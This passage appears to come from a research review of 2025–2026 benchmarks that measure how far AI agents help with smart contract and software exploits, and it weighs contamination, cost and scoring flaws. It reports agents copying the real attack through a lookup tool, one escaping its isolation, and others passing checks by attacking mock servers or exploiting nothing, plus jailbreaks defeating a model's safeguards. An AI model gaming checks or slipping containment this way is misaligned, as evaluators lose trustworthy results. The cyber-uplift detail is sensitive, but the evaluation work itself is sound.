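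The team applied the model to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. AI at the level of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Estimated harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to small reductions in several factors that together had a large effect, and partly to how they produced the numbers. Across the scenarios, AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more.

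Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the others, the team used a language model playing five experts, with one human checking its answers. In the scenario both estimated, the humans expected far larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their model is still useful for showing which assumptions matter and where people disagree, but its estimates are much weaker evidence than a trial.

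AISI's tests are closer to direct measurement. AISI tests models on simulated networks where an attack takes several steps, and on short tasks graded by the skill they would normally require, from that of a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, to that of an expert. These grades help to show how far a model might lower the skill required. But even if a model completes an expert task by itself, a non-expert might not be able to direct it to a useful target or recognise a wrong answer.

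Budgets also affect the comparison. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, argue that evaluations usually measure the best an agent can do with generous resources, whereas in practice every query and tool call costs money. They compare models at fixed costs, on both offensive challenges and defensive investigations. On this view, TxRay's 92 per cent should be compared with what a cheaper tool could achieve for the same money. One TxRay run costs about as much as 60 runs of TracExp, although repeating TracExp would not help when its starting transaction lacks essential information.

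### Losses by cause

A test that counts every attack equally can also misrepresent harm. In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) classified 218 thefts and exploits between January 2022 and March 2026, with total losses of about $7.76 billion.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share of losses (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | 24.4 |
| Phishing and social engineering | 12 | 19.5 |
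| Faulty access control | 30 | 12.8 |
| Price manipulation | 43 | 8.6 |
| Flaws in bridges between blockchains | 4 | 7.6 |
| Forged or reused signatures | 2 | 6.6 |
| Errors in a contract's logic | 37 | 3.8 |
| Five other named causes | 38 | 16.2 |

Stolen keys and phishing together account for 43.9 per cent of the losses. (Beyer's abstract gives 49.6 per cent, but the detailed figures do not support this.) Rebuilding an exploit from a transaction does not test the ability to steal a key or deceive an employee, so even a perfect score on this task would concern the causes of at most 56 per cent of past losses.

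These shares depend heavily on a few cases. The eight largest incidents make up just over half of the total, and one of them, the $1.44 billion theft from Bybit, accounts for about 95 per cent of the phishing losses. Without Bybit, phishing would fall to about 1 per cent of the remaining total and stolen keys would rise to about 30 per cent. The shares also depend on how incidents are classified. Wang and colleagues counted the Bybit theft as a supply-chain attack. TxRay cannot reproduce the theft under either classification.

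AI may also give uplift for the causes of loss that TxRay's test leaves out, such as phishing, for which Murray and colleagues estimated the largest increase. The share of losses from each cause could also change. Thieves may have concentrated on keys and employees partly because few people could exploit contracts, and if agents make contract exploits easier, more of the losses could come from them.

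## Smart contract tests with and without the answer

TxRay's tests did not measure whether an agent could find and exploit a flaw without a record of the attack. Other researchers have tested agents that start with only the vulnerable contract. In one experiment, an agent tried to exploit the contracts from the same incidents with and without access to the original attack.

### Twenty price manipulations

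Daejun Park and Matt Gleason of a16z crypto published this experiment in 2026. They chose 20 past attacks on Ethereum from the DeFiHackLabs collection, all involving price manipulation. In a typical case, a lending service values a borrower's collateral using the balances in an exchange. The attacker takes out a flash loan, which can be very large but must be repaid within the same transaction, and uses it to distort those balances. The collateral then appears to be worth far more than it is, so the attacker borrows more than its real value and keeps the difference. Seeing that the price could be distorted can be fairly easy, but making a profit takes several steps in the right order, with amounts that cover the costs.

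Park and Gleason tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. They gave it the vulnerable contract's address, a copy of the blockchain from the time of the attack, standard testing tools and a service for looking up source code. They told it to look for price manipulation, but not where the flaw was or how to exploit it. An exploit counted as a success if it made more than $100 on the copied blockchain.

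The agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases. The researchers found that it had used the lookup service to find the real attack and had modelled its exploit on the attacker's transaction. When they cut off access to later transactions and to the rest of the internet, the agent succeeded in only two cases. They then added guidance drawn from the same 20 incidents. It covered every type of flaw in the test and included templates for several kinds of attack. With this guidance, the agent succeeded in 14 cases. An agent once got round the isolation, and Park and Gleason do not say whether that run counted towards any of these scores.

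The fall from ten successes to two on the same incidents is unlikely to be chance, but the rates are uncertain. Two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 30 per cent, and the experiment covered one model and one difficult type of attack. The 70 per cent figure is a ceiling, as the researchers intended, because the guidance came from the answers, and they did not test that guidance on other incidents. Their employer is part of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency projects and so has an interest in how secure they appear, though a notice on the post says the views are the authors' own.

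Park and Gleason report that in every failed case the agent had identified the vulnerability correctly. They had told it what kind of flaw to look for, which makes this less impressive, but the result does show that the agent got stuck after identifying the flaw. In one case, the attacker had used two contracts to borrow repeatedly and drain several markets, but the agent assessed each market separately and decided that the attack would be unprofitable. In another case it found the right strategy, underestimated the profit and gave up.

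The researchers originally required a profit of $10,000. The agent sometimes abandoned a search because it thought this was out of reach, even when the real attacker had taken more than $1 million. When the researchers lowered the threshold to $100, the agent persisted longer and succeeded more often. Some of its failures therefore came from poor estimates of profit, and changing the success check was enough to change its measured ability.

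### Contamination through tools and training data

In the first run, the answers reached the agent through its tools. Evaluators can try to prevent this by blocking all data from after the test's starting point. *CyberChainBench*, for example, uses a proxy that lets agents reach only approved services, and it withholds the tool for examining past transactions when the task is to write an exploit. A list of approved services is not enough if one of them can return later transactions, as happened to Park and Gleason. Evaluators therefore also need to restrict what each service can return and read the agent's logs afterwards, which is how Park and Gleason discovered the problem.

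Isolation does not remove what a model learned in training. The 20 price manipulations came from a public collection, so GPT-5.4 may have learned from accounts of them, and memory could have contributed even to the two successes in isolation. The usual control, as in TxRay's main test, is to use only attacks from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. But outsiders normally have to trust the developer's date, and a later attack may closely resemble an earlier one, as most of the attacks that Cai and colleagues studied did. Each new model also has a later cutoff, which leaves fewer incidents to test it on.

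*CyberChainBench* tests models on 541 incidents and treats the 86 from 2025 onwards as later than every model's training cutoff. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had to identify the type of flaw and the function containing it, it scored 36.3 per cent on earlier incidents and 20.9 per cent on later ones. When it was given both and had to write the exploit, its score fell less, from 44.9 to 38.8 per cent. The developers suggest that published reports help a model recognise a flaw more than they help it write working code.

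That explanation is plausible, but the dividing line is doubtful for models released in 2026. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested several Anthropic models, including Opus 4.7, and gave 1 January 2026 as the latest cutoff among them. If Opus 4.7 had learned about some of the attacks from 2025, the comparison would understate the effect of contamination. It could also overstate that effect if later attacks are harder.

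### A1

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tried to control for both kinds of contamination. Their system, A1, gives a language model the addresses of the target contracts and a point in the blockchain's history. The model can fetch source code, remove comments and unused parts, read a contract's deployment settings, and look up its state at that point. It then writes an exploit, which A1 runs on a copy of the chain. If the exploit makes no profit, the model receives a record of what happened and tries again, with up to five attempts in all. A1 starts each exploit with very large reserves, including 100,000 ETH on Ethereum, so the model doesn't have to arrange a flash loan.

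In the latest version of the paper, from January 2026, Gervais and Zhou report tests on 36 attacks that took place between April 2021 and April 2025. They ran six models twice on each attack, and at least one run succeeded on 26 of the 36. In total, 124 of the 432 runs succeeded, or 29 per cent. The paper gives 16.8 per cent at one point, but its detailed results do not support this. OpenAI's o3-pro did best, succeeding in 54 per cent of its runs at an average cost of $3.59 each.

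Twenty-seven of the attacks came from VERITE, a benchmark published with a fuzzer of the same name. A1 exploited 17 of them, or 63 per cent, compared with 10 for the older fuzzer ItyFuzz. The VERITE fuzzer exploited all 27, but its developers had published only its successes, so comparing it with A1 is unfair. Four of A1's 17 exploits made almost no money. Gervais and Zhou kept them after checking by hand that they were related to the right flaw, but a stricter profit test would lower A1's total to 13 of the 27, or 48 per cent.

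The researchers switched off the models' search and retrieval features to guard against contamination through tools. They also tested for memorised answers by taking eight older contracts that A1 had exploited at its first attempt, removing all the functions and asking the models to identify the vulnerability again. A correct answer without the code would suggest memory. At least one model gave a confident, correct answer for three of the eight contracts, and one made an educated guess about a fourth. The models showed no recognition of the other four.

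Gervais and Zhou conclude that memorisation was limited to a few cases, but one of those was the attack on Uranium. That attack supplied $8.59 million of the $9.33 million that A1 took in simulation, and o3-pro, the model behind A1's best Uranium exploit, still identified the flaw when the functions were removed from the code. The dollar total is therefore weak evidence of what A1 can do with an unfamiliar contract. The test can also miss anything a model would recall only when given the complete code, and the researchers accept that it cannot measure the full extent of memorisation.

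A1 also succeeded on five attacks that happened after the models' cutoffs. These successes are better evidence of skill, but there are only five, and at least two of the attacks date from the same month as o3-pro's cutoff.

None of the six models reproduced any of the remaining ten attacks. Several depended on a precise sequence of token movements that the models did not find. At least one required time to pass between steps, which A1's test did not naturally allow, so that failure may be due more to the test than to the models.

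Gervais and Zhou also calculated when it would pay to scan contracts with a tool like A1. If one contract in 1,000 is exploitable, each scan costs $3, and an attacker and a bounty hunter with the same tool are equally likely to find the flaw first, the attacker breaks even on an exploit worth V dollars when 0.001 × V ÷ 2 = 3, so V is $6,000. A bounty hunter who receives 10 per cent of the exploit's value breaks even when V is $60,000. The formula assumes that the tool never misses a flaw, so the real thresholds would be higher for both. The disadvantage applies only to people who work for bounties, because a contract's operator stands to save the whole amount.

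### SCONE-bench and a scan for new flaws

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built a larger test, SCONE-bench, in a 2025 research project with Anthropic. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, again taken from DeFiHackLabs. The agent receives a contract's source code and details such as its balances. It starts with a million coins of the chain's currency and has an hour to find a flaw and write an exploit. It succeeds if it finishes with at least 0.1 coins more than it started with.

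Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51 per cent, and took $550.1 million in simulation. Each model had eight tries at each contract, and a contract counted as exploited if any of up to 80 attempts worked. The total is a reasonable estimate of what someone with access to all ten models could have done, but it overstates what any one model could do.

The researchers separately reported results for contracts attacked after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, together exploited 19 of 34 such contracts, or 56 per cent, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5, which had the latest cutoff, alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after 1 June 2025. The similar rates on old and recent attacks suggest that memory was not the main reason for the agents' success, though the two figures cover different sets of models.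 Xiao and colleagues caution that some contamination may remain.

Even in an uncontaminated test of this kind, the agent knows that the contract has an exploitable flaw. An attacker looking for new targets does not know this and has to pay for the searches that find nothing. In October 2025 the team measured that cost by running Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on contracts with no known vulnerabilities. The team started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on BNB Smart Chain over the previous six months and kept the 2,849 that implemented a standard type of token, had traded in September, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading.

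Each agent examined every contract once, and both found the same two flaws. One contract's function for estimating rewards also credited the caller with extra tokens. The other contract did not check who was entitled to collect certain fees. In simulation, the two exploits were worth $3,694 in total. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. The flaw was therefore real, but someone else could find it too, so the agents' uplift for that flaw may have been small.

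The GPT-5 scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two exploits, which cost an average of $1,738 each and brought in an average of $1,847, for an average net profit of $109. That figure excludes the cost of building the agent. The first exploit was worth about $2,500, so the scan would have lost money without the second. Xiao and colleagues calculated the profit only for GPT-5, the cheaper of the two models.

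The scan's success rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many exploitable flaws the 2,849 contracts contained. But the scan is the strongest evidence from the 2025 tests that agents can discover flaws, because there were no earlier attacks on these contracts for them to copy or remember.

### Results from 2026

OpenAI, Paradigm (a cryptocurrency investment firm) and OtterSec (a security company) released another benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. It uses 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audit contests, in which independent researchers compete to find flaws in a project's code. The best agent detected 45.6 per cent of the vulnerabilities and scored 72.2 per cent when exploiting a selected subset. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that GPT-5 scored 31.9 per cent on the exploit task and that the leading model, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out only about six months after GPT-5.

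The smart contract auditing company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found at least four flaws labelled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, raised the problem of contamination, since about 36 of the 40 projects dated from before August 2025. They also pointed to an experiment by EVMbench's developers in which hints from people raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2 to 95.7 per cent. As with Park and Gleason's guidance, much of the measured ability depended on what the evaluators had supplied.

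Peng and colleagues then collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026. Each attack happened after every model in the test had been released, which is a stricter control than a cutoff date because it doesn't depend on the developers' account of their training data. The best agent detected 13 of the 20 flaws on which the researchers could grade it. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22 cases, with up to six hours per attempt, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. One of the three researchers works for BlockSec, a security company, and another was an intern there. The company might benefit from the finding that agents cannot replace human auditors.

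Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic reported a very different result in May 2026. They updated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, which was later than the cutoff of every model they tested. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, exploited all 12 within eight tries each. The table compares the tests that used only attacks from after the models' cutoffs.

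| Test | Models | Tries per model | Attacks | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Six, counted together | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| SCONE-bench, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Peng and colleagues | Five, counted together | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| SCONE-bench, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Better models cannot explain the whole difference, because Peng and colleagues' agents included Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than the Opus 4.5 model that had exploited 13 of 20 contracts in SCONE-bench. Their test was also harder. The agents had one try at each attack instead of eight, and they had to gather information about the contract and obtain the tokens they needed, whereas SCONE-bench supplies the source code, the balances and a very large starting fund. The score of zero shows that agents could fail completely under one demanding set of conditions in March 2026, but it is not a good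 estimate of what the same models could do with more help and more tries.

Mythos Preview's 12 successes out of 12 exceed the 2025 SCONE-bench figures of 65 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 56 per cent for three models together. However, so small a sample is compatible with a true rate as low as about 75 per cent, and Anthropic tested only its own models. One of the 12 contracts was Truebit, which Opus 4.7 also exploited. SCONE-bench requires only a profit, so the Claude models may not have understood the cause of the Truebit attack any better than TxRay, which had explained it incorrectly even with the attacker's transaction. In June Anthropic released a later model, Mythos 5, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks.

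Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation, compared with $4.6 million for the best results in 2025. Cheng and colleagues calculate that takings have doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. This trend is less reliable than it looks because the totals depend on how much money a few contracts happened to hold. In the 2025 test, two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the value.

The *CyberChainBench* scores, from June 2026, are lower, but they are average shares of the reference profit rather than success rates. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7 per cent on 200 contracts, at $2.39 per contract, and Opus 4.7 averaged 42.3 per cent. Agents had half an hour for each contract.

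Other systems have since outperformed A1, even with the same model. With OpenAI's o3, *EvoPoC* succeeded on 29 of 31 attacks from A1's tests, while A1 succeeded on 15. EvoPoC gives the model knowledge extracted from audit reports and past exploits, excluding the test incidents. On a larger set of 88 past attacks, it succeeded at least once on 85. With GPT-5 it succeeded on 69 of the 88, and with all of the added knowledge removed it succeeded on none.

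That comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the knowledge, because EvoPoC's developers had designed the rest of the system around it. A1 has no such store and still exploits many contracts. It is more informative to remove only the knowledge of exploit techniques. EvoPoC then still detected 80 of the flaws but exploited just one, which agrees with Park and Gleason's finding that recognising a flaw is much easier than profiting from it. EvoPoC's results do not separate attacks that occurred before the models' cutoffs from later ones, so memory may have contributed to the total of 85. A bug bounty programme provides better evidence of discovery. EvoPoC reported 21 previously unknown flaws there, and the contracts' developers confirmed or fixed 16 of them.

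The highest success rates can come from the easiest tests. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called KASS that exploited 98 of 104 contracts, or 94 per cent. The contracts came from a well-known public benchmark, averaged only 44 to 130 lines depending on the type of flaw, and were supplied with the flaw's type and location. GPT-5.1 by itself exploited 34 per cent in a single attempt, though it refused about half the tasks. KASS also tried 11 real contracts with publicly recorded flaws and succeeded on nine. In the other two cases, its exploit passed the automatic test without running the vulnerable code, which the researchers found only by inspecting the results themselves.

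None of these later results directly replaces Park and Gleason's two successes in 20 or the $109 profit from the 2025 scan. Park and Gleason's 10 per cent success rate applies to GPT-5.4 under their conditions, and they planned to repeat the experiment with Mythos Preview. The profit figure is also likely to be out of date, because small changes in cost have a large effect on it. If each contract had cost half as much to examine, the average profit from the same two finds would have been about $978.

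## Rebuilding exploits from patches, vulnerability records and rumours

On a blockchain, the record of an attack identifies the vulnerable contract and every step the attacker took. Attacks on ordinary software rarely leave such a public record, but a fix can be nearly as informative. In 2008 Brumley and colleagues derived exploits for five flaws by comparing patched and unpatched programs. Their method worked only when the patch added a check, and it gave little help in turning a crash into control of the program. Language model agents have fewer restrictions, and with open-source software they can start working on an exploit before any user can install the fix.

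### Firefox fixes that had not yet shipped

Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public. It adds security fixes to the public source code before it ships the version that contains them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. The "patch gap" is researchers' term for the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment on this gap by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. They gave the agent a Firefox release, some simple tools and everything that was public on the day of that release, and told it to look for fixes that the release did not yet contain. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German trade report on the study, adds that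 the agent had no further help. It had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose which flaws to use and work out how to combine them.

An attempt succeeded if it produced a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took about 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. Each version was current for just under a week on average, so an attacker who needed the full 48 hours would still have had most of the week to use the exploit.

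The $1,000 covers one version after the setup was complete. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker could use the live internet instead of an offline copy, but might have to repeat some of the preliminary work. The researchers designed the experiment to resemble an unsophisticated attacker with few resources, but they ran it themselves. The experiment is good evidence that the model needed little help after the first instruction, but weaker evidence that a novice could have set it up.

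GLM 5.3 could not always reach the file by working from a fix alone. In one attempt, it used the fix for a memory bug to gain control over memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it away from the file. The attacks on the most recent versions all combined a one-day flaw with an unpublished one (a zero-day), which the model found unaided in every attempt.

The six successes are also not independent, because neighbouring versions share most of their code and several of the attacks used the same unpublished flaw. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect similar attacks to be substantially harder now.

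Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on those too. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Failures of the older exploit generators didn't show what another attacker could do either.

Anyone measuring what a new model would add to patch-based attacks now has to compare it with a model that attackers can already download. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places one such model, GLM-5.3, where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer,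 Z.ai, but Epoch's experience was consistent with their finding, since no provider's safeguards interrupted its experiment.

### Patches without source code

Epoch's agent could read Firefox's source code, but vendors release most commercial software only in compiled form. In June, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on both open-source and compiled-only software for *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026).

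The compiled targets were 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the models received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch, including the old and new versions, a reconstruction of the old version's source code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short advisory. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

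Claude Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched system through 18 of the 21 flaws. It also used eight of them to gain full control of the computer from an account with few privileges, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model gained full control. All 21 flaws are useful only to an attacker who can already run programs on the computer.

The 2008 tool was faster, needing only minutes per flaw, while Mythos Preview took 31 minutes to produce its first crash. But the 2008 takeovers depended on a lucky memory layout, whereas Mythos Preview got past the defences of a current version of Windows.

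Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them, which does not by itself contradict the ratings, because causing a crash does not amount to taking control. It also gained full control through one flaw that Microsoft had labelled "Exploitation Unlikely", which is better evidence that the ratings underestimate what models can do.

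The open-source targets were 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages. Mythos Preview turned 14 of the fixes into crashes and eight into exploits that could run the attacker's code. Its first exploit took just under an hour, while the fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla shipped them. With their safeguards off, Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each.

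These times are the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. An attacker would also have to pay for the slower and failed attempts, but could run the attempts at the same time. The models attacked the engine by itself, while Epoch's agent also had to get through the rest of the browser's defences. Epoch reported attacks on the whole browser with a model anyone could download less than five months after Anthropic published these results with a model it had restricted.

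### Attackers who work from patches

In November 2026 Google's security researchers reported that attackers had automated the whole process of turning patches into exploits. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a general move from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) details the main case, a program called exploit_agent found on an exposed server. The program continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it found a likely flaw, it drafted and ran an exploit with no person involved. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

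The same server held data stolen from victims, so the operator was carrying out real attacks. But it also held tools for guessing passwords, and it is unclear from the data how much, if any, was stolen using exploits based on patches. Web applications are also usually easier targets than browsers, because their source code is often public and an attack rarely requires precise control of memory. Google's finding shows that attackers use the method, but does not measure how often it works.

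The speed of such attacks can be a misleading measure of uplift. In late August, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in the print management software PaperCut. Riley reports that security researchers, including some at Huntress, used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that investigators believe also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. But in 2008, Errata Security already expected somebody to exploit a major flaw within a day.

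But skilled people could not keep up that pace for every patch. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit. The larger gain for a skilled group is probably being able to work through more patches, and exploit_agent was suited to that. Google's researchers also think attackers may use language models more efficiently on one-days than on searching for zero-days, because a patch limits how much code a model has to examine.

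### A rumour of a flaw

An attacker may be able to start before there is a public fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described such a case in August 2026. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes part of his account. Developers had shared a fix for discussion, and releasing it within a week or two would normally have been reasonable. About ten minutes after they shared it, a website was receiving requests that probed for a particular type of flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories.

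*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a more worrying part of the account, in which Madhavapeddy's own agents worked out how to exploit the flaw from only a rough idea of it. They could have done so long before users had a patch.

The probes followed a fix that was already visible, so they are not evidence about rumours. Automated scanners also constantly try common attacks on websites, so the timing alone doesn't prove that anyone had read the fix. The agents' success is direct evidence for the claim, but it is a single case, and the person directing them was an expert on the software.

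The claim is still plausible. An attacker who hears a rumour learns that a flaw exists, and perhaps roughly where it is, which makes a search much more likely to pay for itself. In the 2025 scan of smart contracts for new flaws, nearly all the money went on contracts that yielded nothing. An attacker who had heard that one contract was faulty could have avoided most of that cost.

### How much the agent starts with

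In 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested how much public descriptions of one-day flaws help language model agents exploit them. They reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of 15 flaws when it had the descriptions and 7 per cent, or one flaw, when it did not. None of the other models they tested exploited any of the flaws.

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected that exploits for many of the flaws were already public and that the agent could search the web, so it might have found other people's exploits instead of writing its own. This was difficult to check because the team had withheld its prompts. Two years later, Park and Gleason caught their agent copying a real attack in much the same way, so the objection was reasonable. The 87 per cent figure was not a safe estimate of GPT-4's skill at writing exploits,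 and neither figure is a guide to current models.

CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects, tests agents at four levels of starting information. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on that model's benchmark results, an agent using an older model, GPT-4.1, succeeded on 3.45 per cent of the flaws with the least information and 17.12 per cent with the most.

Scores have since risen greatly. The public leaderboard lists results for the level at which an agent has the unpatched code and a description of the flaw. At that level, Z.ai's GLM 4.7 scored 23.5 per cent and GLM 5.1 scored 68.7 per cent. GLM 5.3 reached 84.5 per cent on CyberGym in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In early September, jyn's *a year to fix security* still ranked it first, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6 per cent.

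Most benchmarks also supply a working copy of the vulnerable software, but *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a CVE identifier, the number under which a public catalogue lists a flaw. The 30 flaws were in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers. An agent had to find out what the flaw was, obtain the right firmware version, extract the vulnerable program, get it running without the device and trigger the flaw.

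He and colleagues gave each of five models three runs at each flaw. Eight of the 150 combinations of flaw and model (5.3 per cent) succeeded, involving only five of the flaws. GLM 5.2, the predecessor of the model in Epoch's study, accounted for five of the eight successes.

In 45.3 per cent of the 450 runs, the agent attacked a simulation of the flaw instead of the real firmware. For example, it might write a small mock server with the same flaw and exploit that. The scoring rules gave such runs no credit for running the firmware or triggering the flaw. A less careful evaluator could have mistaken the output for a working PoC.

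### From a crash to control

CyberGym mainly checks whether the agent's input crashes the vulnerable program, but crashes can far outnumber useful results. According to noze, the search for new flaws that accompanied the benchmark produced 759 crashes in patched software. Of these, 35 still worked on the latest versions, and they represented nine distinct zero-days. Similarly, Mayhem's earlier test on Debian produced hundreds of crashes but only five exploitable bugs.

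Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argue that a single pass or fail hides the difficult part of exploitation. Brumley was the lead author of the 2008 patch paper. Their benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Agents receive the source code, a short description and the patch, and have 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. The success checks cover 16 capabilities at five stages:

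1. Running the code that the patch changed.
2. Triggering the flaw, so that the old and new versions behave differently.
3. Gaining limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attack.
4. Reading or changing memory outside the sandbox.
5. Taking control of the program and running the attacker's own code.

For the middle stages, the checker sets a challenge, such as reading a secret number from memory, with new random values on every attempt, so an agent cannot pass by claiming success or printing a number it has seen before. AEG's final test, which checked whether a command shell opened, had a similar purpose but recorded only complete success.

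In May 2026, the eight publicly available models routinely reached the first two stages but rarely got much further. GPT-5.5 took control of the program through one flaw. When it used OpenAI's command-line tool, it also ran its own code through that flaw. Mythos Preview ran its own code through 18 of the 41 flaws. By early September, jyn listed GPT-6 Astra at 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.5 per cent. Lee and Brumley's conclusion that public models could not reliably get past the sandbox was out of date in less than four months.

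ExploitGym is broader, with 898 tasks covering ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, but according to Lee and Brumley it records only success or failure and relies on a language model to judge which. It also limits agents by time, and some models took about eight times as many turns as others in two hours, so a model could do badly because its provider's service was slow. ExploitBench avoids this by limiting turns, but in a real patch gap a slower model would be less useful to an attacker.

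An automatic check can also pass an agent that exploited nothing. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts at security puzzles in which an agent must recover a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Depending on the benchmark, the logs contained evidence of a real exploit for only 62 to 87 per cent of the recovered flags. In the other cases the agent had, for example, found the flag exposed or worked it out by reasoning alone, which is sometimes legitimate. Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 per cent and changed the ranking.

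### Why the scores can all be right

The results all date from 2026, but they range from 5.3 to 100 per cent. The table gives the best result from each test, ordered roughly from the least to the most demanding definition of success.

| Test | Starting information | Success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Unpatched code and a description | A crash | GLM 5.3, 84.5% |
| ReproBench | CVE identifier | Triggering the flaw in real firmware | GLM 5.2, 5 of 30 flaws |
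| ExploitBench | Code, description and patch | Up to 16 capabilities in V8 | GPT-6 Astra, 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | One security fix and its severity | Running code in the JavaScript engine | Mythos Preview, 8 of 18 fixes |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Compiled versions and an advisory | Full control from a limited account | Mythos Preview, 8 of 21 flaws |
| Ament and colleagues | A Firefox release and public fixes | Reading a visitor's file through the whole browser | GLM 5.3, 6 of 6 releases |

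ReproBench's low score comes largely from the difficulty of getting the firmware to run. An agent got the real program running well enough for near-full marks in only 11 of the 150 combinations, and in eight of those 11 (73 per cent) it also triggered the flaw. That rate is not far below the leading CyberGym scores, though the comparison is rough because the firmware that was easiest to run may also have had the easiest flaws. An attacker could avoid much of this difficulty by buying the device, so the 5.3 per cent is a better estimate of how well agents can replace an analyst than of the danger to device owners.

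Epoch's six out of six and Anthropic's eight out of 18 differ partly because they count different things. Anthropic counted fixes, and its agent had to work on the flaw behind the one fix it was given. Epoch counted releases, and its agent could choose among all the pending fixes. If an agent has an 8 in 18 chance of exploiting the flaw behind any one fix, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of exploiting at least one of five is 1 − (10/18)⁵, or about 95 per cent. Real fixes are not independent, and a flaw in the engine alone would not always be enough to reach a file, but the calculation shows how a moderate success rate per fix can leave almost every release open to attack.

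GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench also does not contradict Epoch's failure against Chrome. Epoch tested a different model, and V8 is only one part of the browser. An attacker who runs code inside V8 normally still has to escape Chrome's separate sandbox around each web page to reach the visitor's files. ExploitBench supplies one patch known to matter, while Epoch's agent had to find the useful changes itself.

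## What developers of exploit agents have released and withheld

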